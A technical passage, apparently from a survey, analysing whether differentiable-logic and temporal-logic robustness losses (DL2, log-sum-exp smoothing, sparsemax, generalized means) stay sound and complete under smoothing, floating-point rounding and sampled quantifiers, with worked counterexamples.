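The 2023 definition of soundness requires every fully true formula to be provable, so it needs a value for full truth. Ślusarz and colleagues object that Varnai and Dimarogonas never assigned a value to the constant True, so they try infinity. But no comparison of real numbers has an infinite value. For example, 3 ≤ 5 has the value 2 and 3 = 3 has the value 0. The soundness proof therefore succeeds only because it has no comparisons to check. The logic is technically sound, and the "no" for soundness in the paper's summary table reflects the judgement that such a theorem is worthless.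 The logic is incomplete under this choice, since 3 ≤ 5 is provable but its value is not infinite.

Ślusarz and colleagues mention a possible repair that assigns infinity to true comparisons and minus infinity to false ones. The theorem would then no longer be vacuous, but the loss would again be the flat 0/1 indicator.

The 2024 paper replaces the single value with two ranges, where at least 0 means true and below 0 means false. The language has no negation, and its comparisons are ≤ and =, both true when their margin is exactly 0. With these restrictions the induction works. An "and" has a value of at least 0 exactly when all its parts do, and an "or" exactly when at least one part does.

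This soundness result also includes completeness, as DL2's two-sided soundness does, because every real number falls into one of the two ranges. In this restricted language, a formula is therefore true exactly when its value is at least 0.

The equivalence is also close to one that Varnai and Dimarogonas stated in 2020. Their first property, "Soundness", requires a robustness of at least 0 if and only if the signal satisfies the specification, although Affeldt and colleagues write that STL came without a soundness statement. Varnai and Dimarogonas apply the property to every formula, including negated ones, but ¬(3 = 3) is a counterexample. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues added a checked proof and the restriction that makes the statement true.

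The restricted language can express the usual requirement that a network's output shift by at most δ. The robustness of this requirement is δ minus the shift. The language cannot express the negated specifications that a search for counterexamples uses. At y = 1 and z = 1, the negated running example, (1 < y) ∨ (2 < z ∧ z < 5), has the value max(0, min(−1, 4)) = 0. If 0 counts as true, the search reports this point as a counterexample even though it satisfies the original specification. Requiring a strictly positive value for the negated formula avoids this false alarm.

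Whether the sign theorem holds for implication depends on how implication is defined. In their 2026 paper, Affeldt and colleagues treat positive values as true and negative ones as false, and they add a version of STL that uses the minimum and maximum. In this version, an implication has the value infinity when the premise's value is no higher than the conclusion's, and otherwise it has the conclusion's value. This rule suits the algebra they study, but it does not preserve the sign theorem. For example, "5 ≤ 3 implies 6 ≤ 3" is true in the Boolean semantics because its premise is false. But the premise has the value −2 and the conclusion −3, so the implication has the value −3, which counts as false. Conversely, "3 = 3 implies ¬(3 = 3)" is false, but both sides have the value 0, so the implication has the value infinity, which counts as true. Defining "φ implies ψ" as ¬φ ∨ ψ preserves the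 sign theorem and gives these two formulas the values 2 and 0.

### Turning robustness into a loss

Robustness increases as a specification comes closer to being satisfied and then as the margin of satisfaction grows, so the simplest loss is its negative. No value of this loss marks the end of training, because a network could lower it forever by satisfying an easy requirement with ever wider margins. Averaging over data points makes this worse because it can hide a violation. For example, robustness values of 5 and −1 average to 2, even though the second point violates the specification.

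A hinge removes this problem. Varnai and Dimarogonas penalise only negative robustness in their learning method, so a formula that is already satisfied earns nothing extra. With a margin m, the general form is

max(0, m − robustness).

This loss is zero exactly when the robustness is at least m. It is never negative, so its average over many data points is zero only if it is zero at each one.

With m = 0, zero loss means the robustness is at least 0, which includes the ambiguous case of exactly 0. Training makes this case more likely than chance, because the hinge loss stops raising the robustness once it reaches 0. For the atom y < 1, descent can therefore stop at exactly y = 1, where the loss is zero but the atom is false.

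Any m above 0 excludes the ambiguous case. If the loss is zero, the robustness is at least m and so positive, which means the formula is true by the sign theorem. This also holds for formulas with negations and strict comparisons, without a jump like DL2's. If the formula uses the minimum and maximum, then by the perturbation theorem it also stays true whenever every atom's value changes by less than m.

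The margin makes the loss incomplete, as in the tightened hinge max(y − 0.9, 0) for y ≤ 1, and can make zero loss impossible. If y must lie between 0.95 and 1, the robustness never exceeds 0.025, so with m = 0.1 the loss never falls below 0.075.

Equalities are the extreme case because their robustness is never above 0, so their loss is never below the margin m. The specification has to allow a tolerance, for example |a − b| ≤ 0.01. Its robustness reaches 0.01 when a and b are equal, so a margin of up to 0.01 is attainable. The tolerance also gives negation a sensible meaning, since |3 − 3| ≤ 0.01 has the value 0.01 and its negation has −0.01. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues suggested a similar "approximate 0" as a possible way to bring negation back.

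The size of m has a clear meaning only if the atoms use comparable units. A margin of 0.1 may be large for a probability but negligible for a distance in millimetres. Dividing an atom's function by a positive constant doesn't change its sign, so a developer can rescale the atoms first and then choose a single margin.

The meaning of the margin m also depends on how "and" is computed. With the minimum, a robustness of at least m implies that every part has a value of at least m. The Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction with ν = 1 combines the values 1 and 2 into about 1.27, so a margin of 1.2 gives zero loss even though the first part's value is only 1. The formula is still true because the sign is correct, but someone who needs a margin of 1.2 for each requirement has to check the parts separately. Many other smooth replacements for the minimum and maximum do not preserve even the sign, so with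 them a small positive m may not guarantee that the formula is true.

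## How do smoothing and rounding break the guarantee, and what repairs it?

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic and exact minimum, maximum and hinge functions. Software often replaces these functions with smooth approximations, and it always rounds. Either smoothing or rounding can give a false formula zero loss or positive robustness.

### Why people smooth the exact functions

The hinge has a corner at the comparison's threshold, and the maximum has one wherever its two largest inputs are equal. Plain gradient descent can handle isolated corners, but many faster optimisers cannot. *Smooth Operator* (Pant, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) plans robot paths with a method that builds a quadratic model of the problem at every step, and the method's convergence theorem requires constraints with well-behaved second derivatives.

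Exact methods exist, but they encode each minimum and maximum with integer variables, one for every atom at every time step. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, point out that computation time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. In a comparison by Pant and colleagues, an exact tool took 54 seconds on average to find a satisfying path of 200 steps, while their smooth method took 4 seconds.

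Smoothing also spreads the gradient, which the exact maximum passes only to its largest part.

### How far log-sum-exp can be wrong

The most common smooth maximum of M numbers a₁, …, a_M is *log-sum-exp*:

(1/k) × ln(e^(ka₁) + … + e^(ka_M)).

The sharpness k is a positive number that the user chooses. The smooth minimum negates the numbers, applies the smooth maximum and negates the result.

To bound the error, let a be the largest of the numbers. The sum contains the term e^(ka), and none of its M terms is larger, so it lies between e^(ka) and M × e^(ka). Taking the logarithm and dividing by k gives

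a ≤ smooth maximum ≤ a + ln(M)/k.

By negation, the smooth minimum is never above the true minimum and is at most ln(M)/k below it. The error is largest when all the numbers are equal.

With k = 10 and two equal parts, the error is ln(2)/10 ≈ 0.069. An "or" whose parts both have robustness −0.03 is false but scores about +0.039, so the smooth logic is unsound. An "and" whose parts both have robustness 0.03 is true but scores about −0.039, so the logic is also incomplete.

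Smoothing can remove a requirement altogether. In the running example, the forbidden gap between z = 2 and z = 5 is wide, and the "or" scores −1.43 at its midpoint with k = 10, which is correctly negative. If the specification were z ≤ 2 or z ≥ 2.1 instead, both atoms would have robustness −0.05 at the midpoint, but the "or" would score +0.019. This is its lowest score at any z, so the smooth formula would be positive everywhere and the gap would disappear. Smoothing removes every gap narrower than 2 ln(2)/k, about 0.14 here.

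Formulas about time can combine many equal values. Suppose a robot must stay clear of an obstacle until it reaches its goal, but at step 1 it cuts 0.2 metres into the forbidden zone. It could reach the goal at any of 100 later steps, and all its other margins are at least 1 metre. The violation comes before every possible arrival, so all 100 arrival times have the value −0.2. Their smooth maximum exceeds −0.2 by ln(100)/10 ≈ 0.46, so the violated formula scores about +0.26.

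*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for "until". It also gives a practical example in which an optimiser was required to find a path for a simulated vehicle with non-negative log-sum-exp robustness, and returned one that violated the specification.

### Requiring a margin

The simplest repair keeps log-sum-exp and raises the threshold that the smooth robustness must exceed. Pant and colleagues prove that the smooth robustness of a formula differs from the exact robustness by at most a number δ, which depends on the formula, on k and on the accuracy of their separate approximation of distances. It doesn't depend on the signal, so one can compute it in advance. It goes to 0 as k grows and the approximation of distances becomes more accurate. The theorem covers discrete-time signals and formulas with bounded time intervals.

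If the smooth robustness is greater than δ, the exact robustness is positive and the formula is true. Pant and colleagues therefore require a smooth robustness of at least δ. The inequality should be strict, because when the smooth robustness equals δ, the exact robustness can be 0, which doesn't determine whether the formula is true.

In the running example, only the "or" can push the score too high, so a pass mark of ln(2)/k is enough to restore the guarantee. With k = 10, the pass mark is 0.069, and the example with both disjuncts at robustness −0.03 fails, as it should. Some true formulas also fail. If one disjunct has robustness 0.05 and the other −1, the "or" scores 0.05 and fails even though it is true. For an "eventually" over 1,000 steps with the same k, the pass mark rises to 0.69.

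### Approximating from below

Gilpin and colleagues instead replace the smooth maximum with an average that weights each part aᵢ by e^(kaᵢ). An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. They keep the log-sum-exp minimum, which never exceeds the true minimum, so neither operation now overestimates the true value.

The direction of the errors determines which guarantee holds, if any. If the smooth minimum and maximum both err downwards, a positive score implies positive robustness, so the measure is sound. If both err upwards, a true formula never gets a negative score, but a false one may get a positive score. Log-sum-exp errs downwards for the minimum and upwards for the maximum, so it offers neither guarantee. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) considers two smooth minima and two smooth maxima, which a user can combine in four ways.

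The soundness theorem of Gilpin and colleagues holds for discrete-time signals and formulas with bounded time intervals. It also requires that negation apply only to atoms, because negating a larger formula would turn an underestimate into an overestimate. Any formula can be rewritten in this form.

The second theorem establishes completeness in the limit, meaning that for any signal, formula and tolerance, a large enough sharpness brings the smooth robustness within that tolerance of the exact robustness. As stated, the theorem allows the required sharpness to depend on the signal. The proof also divides by the difference between the two largest parts, so it does not cover the case where they are equal.

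A part that lies d below the largest lowers the average by at most d × e^(−kd), which is never more than 1/(ek), where e ≈ 2.718. The smooth maximum of M parts is therefore at most (M − 1)/(ek) below the true maximum, for any signal, with or without ties.

Even so, completeness in the limit covers only formulas with positive robustness. At y = 1, the formula "y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1" is true with robustness 0, but its smoothed score is −ln(2)/k, which is negative for every k. Even with positive robustness, a formula can need a high sharpness k. An "always" over 1,000 steps with a margin of 0.03 at each step gets a positive score only when k exceeds about 230.

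Another drawback of the weighted average is that raising a part that lies more than 1/k below the average lowers the result. With k = 10, an "or" with parts 0 and −1 scores about −0.00005, but raising the second part to −0.2 lowers the score to about −0.024. Gradient ascent may therefore push a part of an "or" away from being true.

Gilpin and colleagues compared three measures on a robot-planning task with random starting positions. The resulting paths had an average exact robustness of 0.174 with their measure, −0.120 with log-sum-exp, and −5.467 with the arithmetic-geometric mean robustness of Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, although this last measure is both sound and complete. Gilpin and colleagues suggest that it was hard to optimise because it has many local optima and corners. They also used different optimisation software for it, which may explain some of the difference.

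### Keeping the sign with generalized means

Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, aim for a measure that is smooth, sound and complete without taking a limit. In its simplest version, and leaving out a small smoothing constant ε, an "and" has

- the geometric mean of its parts if all of them are positive
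- minus the root mean square of its negative parts if some are negative, with the other parts counting as 0 in the mean.

Negating the parts, applying this "and", and negating the result gives an "or". The constant ε removes the corner where the two cases meet without changing the sign.

The theorem assumes atoms with continuous derivatives, discrete time and a finite time horizon, and states that a signal satisfies a formula exactly when the value is at least 0. The proof shows something slightly weaker, that the value has the same sign as the exact robustness. As with exact robustness, the stated equivalence fails for some negated formulas when the value is 0.

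These means preserve the sign but not the margin. If the parts of an "and" have robustness 0.01 and 1, the value is about 0.1, ten times the true margin. Conversely, one violation of 0.03 among 100 satisfied steps gives a value of only about −0.003. An optimiser that tolerates small constraint errors might accept such a path.

Uzun and colleagues demonstrate what they gain in return. A vehicle had to enter a circle at one of nine points on its path, but it could move at most 1.5 units between points. With Gilpin's measure, nearly all the gradient went to the point closest to the circle. That point was only one move from the start and could not reach the circle, so the optimiser failed, even though a later point could have reached it. The generalized mean gave every point a share of the gradient and avoided the failure. Gilpin's measure remained sound, since it never scored the failed path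 as satisfying the formula.

### A lower bound whose error does not grow with the number of parts

In October 2026, Damera and colleagues proposed a smooth maximum based on *sparsemax*, a rule that gives some parts a weight of exactly zero. It chooses non-negative weights p₁, …, p_M that add up to 1 and maximise

p₁a₁ + … + p_M a_M − (η/2) × (p₁² + … + p_M²).

The last term is a penalty that favours spreading the weight. Without it, all the weight would go to the largest part and the result would be the exact maximum. The penalty ranges from η/(2M), when all the weights are equal, to η/2, when one part has all the weight. Adding η/(2M) to the result therefore gives a value that never exceeds the true maximum and falls short of it by at most (η/2)(1 − 1/M). A similar shift gives a smooth minimum with the same bound.

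The error is below η/2 for any number of parts M, whereas the error of log-sum-exp grows with ln(M). If η = 0.28 and log-sum-exp uses k = 10, both error bounds are about 0.07 for two parts. For 1,000 parts, the bound is 0.14, compared with 0.69 for log-sum-exp.

The table gives the scores for the two small examples. "Shifted log-sum-exp" subtracts ln(M)/k from the smooth maximum and leaves the minimum unchanged.

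| Measure | False "or", both parts −0.03 | True "and", both parts 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 10 | +0.039 | −0.039 |
| Shifted log-sum-exp, k = 10 | −0.03 | −0.039 |
| Gilpin and colleagues, k = 10 | −0.03 | −0.039 |
| Generalized mean, ε = 10⁻⁸ | −0.030 | 0.030 |
| Sparsemax, η = 0.28 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Damera and colleagues prove that their smooth robustness never exceeds the exact robustness, so a smooth robustness of at least m implies an exact robustness of at least m. The generalized mean does not guarantee this. They also prove that the errors add up along each chain of nested operators. The theorem applies to sampled signals and formulas with negation only on atoms, when the arithmetic is exact.

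Sparsemax also keeps more of the gradient on violations in long signals. Suppose the value at one time step of an "always" is 0.1 below the values at 1,000 others. At η = 0.28, sparsemax gives that step a weight of about 0.36. Log-sum-exp with the same worst-case error gives it about 0.12, and this weight shrinks as the signal gets longer. In a simulation of a robot arm working next to a person, the weight that shifted log-sum-exp gave to the violating samples fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, while the weight that sparsemax gave them stayed at 1.

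The zero weights also reduce computation. Damera, Matheu and colleagues used them in *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) to make an optimiser run up to 27 times faster than with shifted log-sum-exp. They also cite a 2025 method by Han and colleagues that removes the smoothing error by adding variables and constraints to the optimisation problem.

### What the machine-checked limit theorems cover

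Another line of work uses Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify smooth losses and generate their code. In 2022, *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* gave a loss for linear temporal logic on finite traces, a language for statements about finite sequences of states, and proved its derivative correct. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Chevallier, Smola and colleagues rebuilt the loss for the arrays of numbers that deep-learning software uses.

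Their loss uses log-sum-exp with a smoothing parameter γ, which equals 1/k. At γ = 0 the definitions switch to the exact minimum, maximum and hinge. The main theorem has two parts:

- At γ = 0, the loss is never negative.
- As γ goes to 0, the loss goes to 0 if and only if the formula is true.

The proof first shows by induction that the loss at γ = 0 is zero exactly when the formula is true, and then that the loss changes continuously with γ. But the loss is differentiable everywhere only for γ > 0, so training uses values of γ for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

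At any fixed γ > 0, a false formula can have a loss of exactly 0. Suppose a specification requires at least one of three outputs to be at most 1, and all three exceed 1 by γ ln(2). Each atom then has the loss γ ln(1 + 2) = γ ln(3). The smooth minimum of three equal numbers is γ ln(3) lower than each of them, so the formula has zero loss. With γ = 0.1, the three outputs are about 1.069. Adding a fourth such output as an alternative would make the loss negative, about −0.029, which could cancel a positive loss elsewhere in an average over many examples.

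This does not contradict the theorem. If the three outputs stay at 1.069 and γ falls to 0.01, the loss rises to 0.058. But at γ = 0.01, outputs of about 1.0069 have zero loss. How small γ must be to make the loss positive depends on the size of the violation, which nobody knows in advance.

*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for signal temporal logic, including signals with irregular sampling. The formula is true if the smooth robustness has a positive limit as γ goes to 0, and false if the limit is negative. If the limit is 0, the formula may be true or false. The paper also proves that the derivative is correct for every γ > 0.

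The undecided case can include large violations. For "always", the printed rule takes the larger of the robustness at each step and the time left until the window opens. If the window opens immediately, that time is 0, so a signal with robustness −5 at the first sample and 3 at a second sample one second later has a limit of 0, although its ordinary robustness is −5.

In both systems, the same definitions accept γ = 0, so a developer can train with a positive γ and then restore the guarantee by evaluating the result again at γ = 0. The linear temporal logic loss at γ = 0 is zero exactly when the formula is true.

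By contrast, Varnai and Dimarogonas's conjunction keeps the sign even when its parameter ν is not taken to a limit. Affeldt and colleagues proved in 2026, in a proof checked with Rocq, that the conjunction's value approaches the minimum as ν grows. This result concerns the size of the value.

### Softplus and the sigmoid

The usual smooth version of the hinge is *softplus*, (1/k) × ln(1 + e^(kt)). It is the log-sum-exp approximation to the maximum of t and 0, so it exceeds the hinge by at most ln(2)/k. Since e^(kt) is always positive, the logarithm is also positive, so softplus never reaches zero.

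| y | Hinge loss of y ≤ 1 | Softplus loss, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0000045 |

If only zero counts as true, an atom with this loss is sound only vacuously, because no output gives zero loss. Training also keeps pushing y down after y meets the requirement, which competes with reducing the prediction loss.

For a single atom, a new threshold restores the equivalence exactly, because y ≤ 1 holds if and only if the softplus loss is at most ln(2)/k. For a sum of losses, multiplying this threshold by the number of atoms can accept violations. With k = 10, two atoms at their limits have a total loss of 0.139, but a threshold of 0.139 would also accept an atom violated by 0.05, whose loss is 0.097, if the other atom's loss were close to 0. Keeping the single-atom threshold of 0.069 for the sum is sound, since each loss must then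 be at most 0.069, but it rejects the case where both atoms are at their limits.

In fuzzy logics, the degree of a learned atom often comes from the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The sigmoid stays below 1 for a similar reason: in exact arithmetic, e^(−x) is positive for every real x.

Rounding changes this because single precision, the 32-bit number format common in deep learning, cannot distinguish 1 + e^(−17) from 1. The computed sigmoid is therefore exactly 1 for x above about 17. Softplus can round to zero in the same way if the software adds 1 and e^(kt) before taking the logarithm. With k = 10, this happens when y is below about −0.7. These zeros don't break soundness, because they occur only where the atom y ≤ 1 is true by a wide margin.

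### When rounding creates a false zero

DL2 multiplies the losses of the disjuncts in an "or", and this product can round to zero even when the formula is false. Suppose ten disjuncts each have a loss of 10⁻⁵. Their product is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the smallest positive number in single precision is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the loss as 0. This is called *underflow*.

The violations don't have to be tiny. If an "eventually" over 50 steps is violated by 0.1 at every step, the product is also 10⁻⁵⁰. In 16-bit half precision, the product rounds to 0 with just two disjuncts violated by 10⁻⁴. Double precision, with 64 bits, can store much smaller products but still has a limit. If 65 disjuncts are each violated by 10⁻⁵, the product is 10⁻³²⁵, which is stored as 0. The slopes shrink along with the product, so gradient descent gets little or no signal to correct the violation.

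In the DL2 rules from Fischer and colleagues, rounding breaks only one of the three conditions in the induction, the one for "or". The condition for comparisons holds because, in standard floating-point arithmetic, the difference between two stored numbers is zero only if they are equal, so the hinge is zero exactly when the stored numbers satisfy the comparison. Some hardware replaces the very smallest numbers with zero, which can break this property. The condition for "and" holds because adding non-negative numbers never turns a positive loss into zero.

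Product logic loses information much sooner if the software stores degrees of truth. The "or" of three false atoms, each with degree 0.998, has degree 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision rounds to 1. If the software stored the loss instead, 8 × 10⁻⁹ would not round to 0, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1.

The generalized mean of Uzun and colleagues can have the wrong sign because of rounding. The printed formula multiplies the squares of all the violations before taking a root. For an "eventually" over 110 steps, each violated by 0.03, with equal weights and ε = 10⁻⁸, the product is about 10⁻³³⁵. Double precision stores this as 0, so the result is +0.0001 instead of about −0.03. Averaging the logarithms of the violations avoids the long product.

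Log-sum-exp can overflow because its exponentials can be too large to store. In double precision, e^1000 becomes infinity, so computing the exponentials directly fails for the smooth maximum of 0 and 1 with γ = 0.001. Chevallier and colleagues rewrite the formula for their generated code, but when a is less than b, the printed version factors out a, the smaller number, and still computes e^((b − a)/γ), which is e^1000 here. Factoring out the larger number gives e^(−1000) instead, which rounds harmlessly to 0. Chevallier and colleagues acknowledge that a property proved for real numbers may fail for floating-point numbers, and this applies to any verified loss whose proof uses real numbers.

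For "or", the minimum of the losses is a safe alternative to the product. It returns one of its inputs without rounding, so it is zero only if one of them is, but it passes the gradient to only one part. XSat's distances also avoid underflow. They count steps between floating-point numbers, so every violated comparison has a distance of at least 1, and a product of such distances cannot shrink to zero. However, they give gradient descent no gradient to follow.

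A developer who wants to keep the DL2 product can use it for the gradients and check the formula directly whenever the loss reaches zero. This check evaluates the comparisons and connectives as true or false, which takes almost no extra time and exposes any zero caused by underflow.

This check still applies only to the outputs the computer stores. If exact arithmetic would give y = 1.00000005, single precision stores 1, and the atom y ≤ 1 passes. A specification about the exact outputs therefore needs a margin larger than the network's total rounding error. If that error is below 0.001, for example, checking that the stored output satisfies y ≤ 0.999 ensures that the exact output satisfies y ≤ 1.

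## What does zero loss on sampled inputs say about all inputs?

The proofs so far cover one input at a time. But a specification usually begins "for all x in a region", and a region contains far more inputs than any computer can evaluate. The loss for such a specification must combine the losses at individual inputs into one number, and what zero means depends on the rule for combining them.

### Worst case, average and sample

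Let L(x) be the loss of the postcondition at input x. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the postcondition holds at x.

| Reading of "for all" | Combined loss | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | the largest L(x) in the region | the postcondition holds at every input in the region |
| Average | the mean of L(x) under a probability distribution | it holds with probability one |
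| Finite sample | the sum or mean of L(x) over the sampled inputs | it holds at the sampled inputs |

The worst case is the literal reading, and the one that the inner search aims at.

Software can compute the loss only over a finite sample. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* describes an earlier method that turns "for all" into a long "and" over a minibatch, the small group of examples used in one training step, and notes that this loses soundness. Logic Tensor Networks also let each variable range over a finite list. Ślusarz and colleagues object that training data only stand in for an unknown distribution. *NeSyCat* (2026) accepts the objection and replaces the finite sums with integrals over a distribution. In the simplest case, its "for all" is the geometric mean of the degrees of truth, which is 1 only if the degree is 1 with probability one. In practice, training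 still has to estimate this integral from finitely many inputs.

### What a zero average proves

Suppose the average of L is exactly zero. For each positive whole number n, consider the inputs whose loss is at least 1/n. If these inputs have probability q, they contribute at least q/n to the average, so q must be 0. Every input with a positive loss belongs to one of these sets, and countably many sets of probability zero together have probability zero. The specification therefore holds *almost everywhere*, meaning that violations have probability zero.

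A network can violate a specification even when its loss is zero on every sampled input. For example, the small network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. The specification |x| > 0 fails only at x = 0, where the DL2 loss is the constant ξ. The loss is 0 everywhere else, so its average over the interval from −1 to 1 is zero.

If L is continuous, a zero average rules out violations everywhere in the distribution's *support*, which is the set of inputs x₀ such that every ball around x₀ has positive probability. Suppose L(x₀) = c > 0 at some x₀ in the support. By continuity, L exceeds c/2 throughout some ball around x₀. If that ball has probability q > 0, the average is at least cq/2, so it can't be zero.

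DL2 losses are continuous if the network is continuous and the formula uses only ≤, =, "and" and "or". When the loss is continuous, a zero average under the uniform distribution on a box means the worst-case loss on that box is also zero. A zero average proves nothing about inputs outside the distribution's support. For example, if inputs come only from the interval between 0 and 0.5, the function f(x) = 10 × max(x − 0.5, 0) has zero average loss for the specification f(x) ≤ 1, but f(0.7) = 2, which violates it.

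A family of quantifiers connects the average with the worst case. Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, in *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, use truth values from 0 to infinity. If the loss is the reciprocal of the truth value, their "for all" has the loss

(average of Lᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average loss. Suppose the loss is 1 on one per cent of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The result is 0.01 at p = 1, 0.1 at p = 2 and about 0.63 at p = 10, and it tends to 1 as p grows. For every positive p, however, the result is zero exactly when L is zero almost everywhere. The limit as p grows is the *essential supremum*, which also ignores violations of probability zero, such as the one at x = 0 above. *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) continues the work of formalising these quantifiers.

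The placement of a quantifier can also change the loss. Suppose A has loss 1 at one input and 0 at another, and B has the reverse. In DL2, "for all x, A and B" has a worst-case loss of 1, while "for all x, A, and for all x, B" has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. Ślusarz and colleagues point out that only Gödel's minimum and maximum always give the two versions the same value. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) adds that, among several known fuzzy logics, only Gödel's has a sound and complete extension to quantifiers. The mismatch in DL2 doesn't affect when the loss is zero, because each version is zero exactly when both A and B hold at every input.

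### Zero at every sample, violated nearly everywhere

Let the specification be f(x) ≤ 1 for all x between 0 and 1, and let the samples be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Define

f(x) = 1000 × (distance from x to the nearest sample).

The function f is 0 at all eleven samples, so the loss is zero, but at x = 0.05, f is 50. The specification holds only within 0.001 of a sample, so it fails on 98 per cent of the interval. Since f is piecewise linear, a ReLU network can compute it exactly. The loss is also flat around every sample, so further training on the same samples would change nothing.

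The construction works for any finite sample, but needs a larger factor if the samples are closer together. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme function, but zero loss at the samples doesn't rule it out. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) similarly note in *DeepSaDe* that, for constraint penalties in general, other inputs may still violate the constraint even if training removes every violation from the training set.

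### DL2's search for a counterexample

Fischer and colleagues start from a goal that mixes two of the readings. They draw a data point x from a distribution, let a second input z range over a set, and look for the weights that maximise

the probability, over x, that φ(x, z) holds for all z in the set.

This is the same as minimising the probability that x has a counterexample z. An adversary searches for a counterexample z* for the current weights by minimising L(¬φ) over z. An optimiser then changes the weights to make φ hold at z*, by lowering the average of L(φ) at the pairs (x, z*).

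If the adversary's search is exact, DL2's equivalence for a fixed input extends to the whole set, so the optimiser's loss for x is zero exactly when φ holds for every z in the set. If a counterexample exists, the adversary returns a z* that violates φ, because the loss of ¬φ is sound and complete. The optimiser's loss, which is L(φ) at z*, is then positive. If no counterexample exists, φ holds at any z* the adversary returns, so the loss is zero.

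The adversary works with ¬φ because the loss of φ itself gives it no direction. Suppose φ is f(z) ≤ 1 and the search begins where f is 0.4. The loss max(f − 1, 0) is zero and flat there. The loss of the negation, 1 < f, is 0.6 and falls as f rises. But the negation's loss is zero at every violation, so the search may stop at a point where f is 1.01 even if f reaches 5 elsewhere in the set. The optimiser would then receive a loss of 0.01, whereas the worst-case loss is 4. If the search is exact, the loss at the point it finds is zero in the same cases as the worst-case loss, but the two can otherwise differ widely.

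Strict inequalities cause a smaller problem. Let f(z) = 1 − z² for z between −1 and 1, so that f(z) ≤ 1 always holds. The loss of the negation, f(z) > 1, is z² everywhere except at z = 0, where it is ξ. This loss gets arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so it has no minimum. A program that rounds tiny losses to zero would report a false counterexample. This does not affect training, because the optimiser evaluates the loss of φ at the reported point, and that loss is zero.

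In practice, Fischer and colleagues replace the exact search with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts at a point in the set and takes a step that lowers L(¬φ). If the step leaves the set, PGD moves the point back to the nearest point inside. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the current point. The set must be convex and easy to project onto, such as a box or a ball. DL2 also applies this approach to pairs of inputs, each in its own ball, requiring the outputs to differ by less than a constant times the distance between the inputs. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, however, describes the approach as limited to robustness properties.

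That rule has an exact worst case when the two balls overlap. The search may then pick the same point in both, and the rule requires 0 < 0, which no network can satisfy. A gradient search would rarely land on two identical points, so it would rarely expose the problem.

Gradient search can also miss ordinary violations. Consider a function f on the interval from −1 to 1 that consists of straight lines through these points:

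| z | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The specification f(z) ≤ 1 fails around z = 0.8. A search that starts at z = 0 climbs left to a local maximum at z = −0.5, where f is 0.8. It finds no violation, so the training loss is zero and the weights aren't corrected. A start to the right of 0.5 would have found the violation, but only a quarter of the interval lies there, so ten random starts would all miss it with a probability of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. For a real network, nobody knows what share of starting points would lead to a violation.

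A zero loss in DL2 training therefore means that the search found no violation, and the search covers only the neighbourhoods of the training points. If 60,000 images of 784 pixels each get a neighbourhood of ±0.1 per pixel, the neighbourhoods together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the space of possible images. Most of that space is noise, but future photographs also lie outside the neighbourhoods.

Capucci and colleagues state that the adversarial search "discharges the quantifier" outside the logic, and that their theorem covers only the remaining formula, evaluated at concrete numbers.

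### A quantifier that makes every formula true

Ślusarz and colleagues wanted to bring "for all" inside the logic. Their 2023 definition uses the reversed scale, on which larger values are truer. Let g(x) be the value of a formula at x, let x_min be the input where g is lowest, and let p be the probability density of the inputs. The value of "for all x" is

the limit, as γ goes to 0, of the integral of p(x) g(x) over the ball of radius γ around x_min.

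The idea is to average g over a shrinking ball around the worst input. But the printed formula omits the division by the ball's probability that an average requires. If the density is bounded and g is finite, the integral shrinks to 0 with the ball, whatever the specification.

If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the false statement "for all x, 3 ≤ 1" has the DL2 value −2 at every x. If the worst input lies inside the interval, the integral is −2 × 2γ = −4γ, which tends to 0 as γ does, and in DL2 the value 0 means true. In a fuzzy logic, the integral also tends to 0, but there 0 means false, so the true statement "for all x, 1 ≤ 3" would be fully false. Taken literally, the definition makes DL2 unsound for formulas with quantifiers. It also makes the fuzzy soundness theorems vacuous for formulas that begin with "for all", because no such formula reaches the value 1.

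Ślusarz and colleagues give the same integral in the conference and extended versions. In the extended version's proofs, however, they treat the quantifier as a minimum and argue that if the lowest value is full truth, then every value is. This is correct for a minimum, so the theorems hold if the definition is changed to a minimum. Dividing by the probability of the ball is a weaker repair, because it leaves the quantifier undefined when the worst input lies outside the support.

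Their worked loss for ε-δ-robustness has two further slips, also present in both versions. The product contains the premise |x − x̂| ≤ ε where it should contain the premise's negation. When the premise is true, its value is 0, so the product is 0 and the formula counts as true whatever the network does. When the premise is false, the loss penalises large changes in the output, even though the specification doesn't constrain the output there.

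The other slip is a reversed sign in the translation of the upper limit, so the literal formula behaves differently again. For f(x) = 3x, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, consider two inputs:

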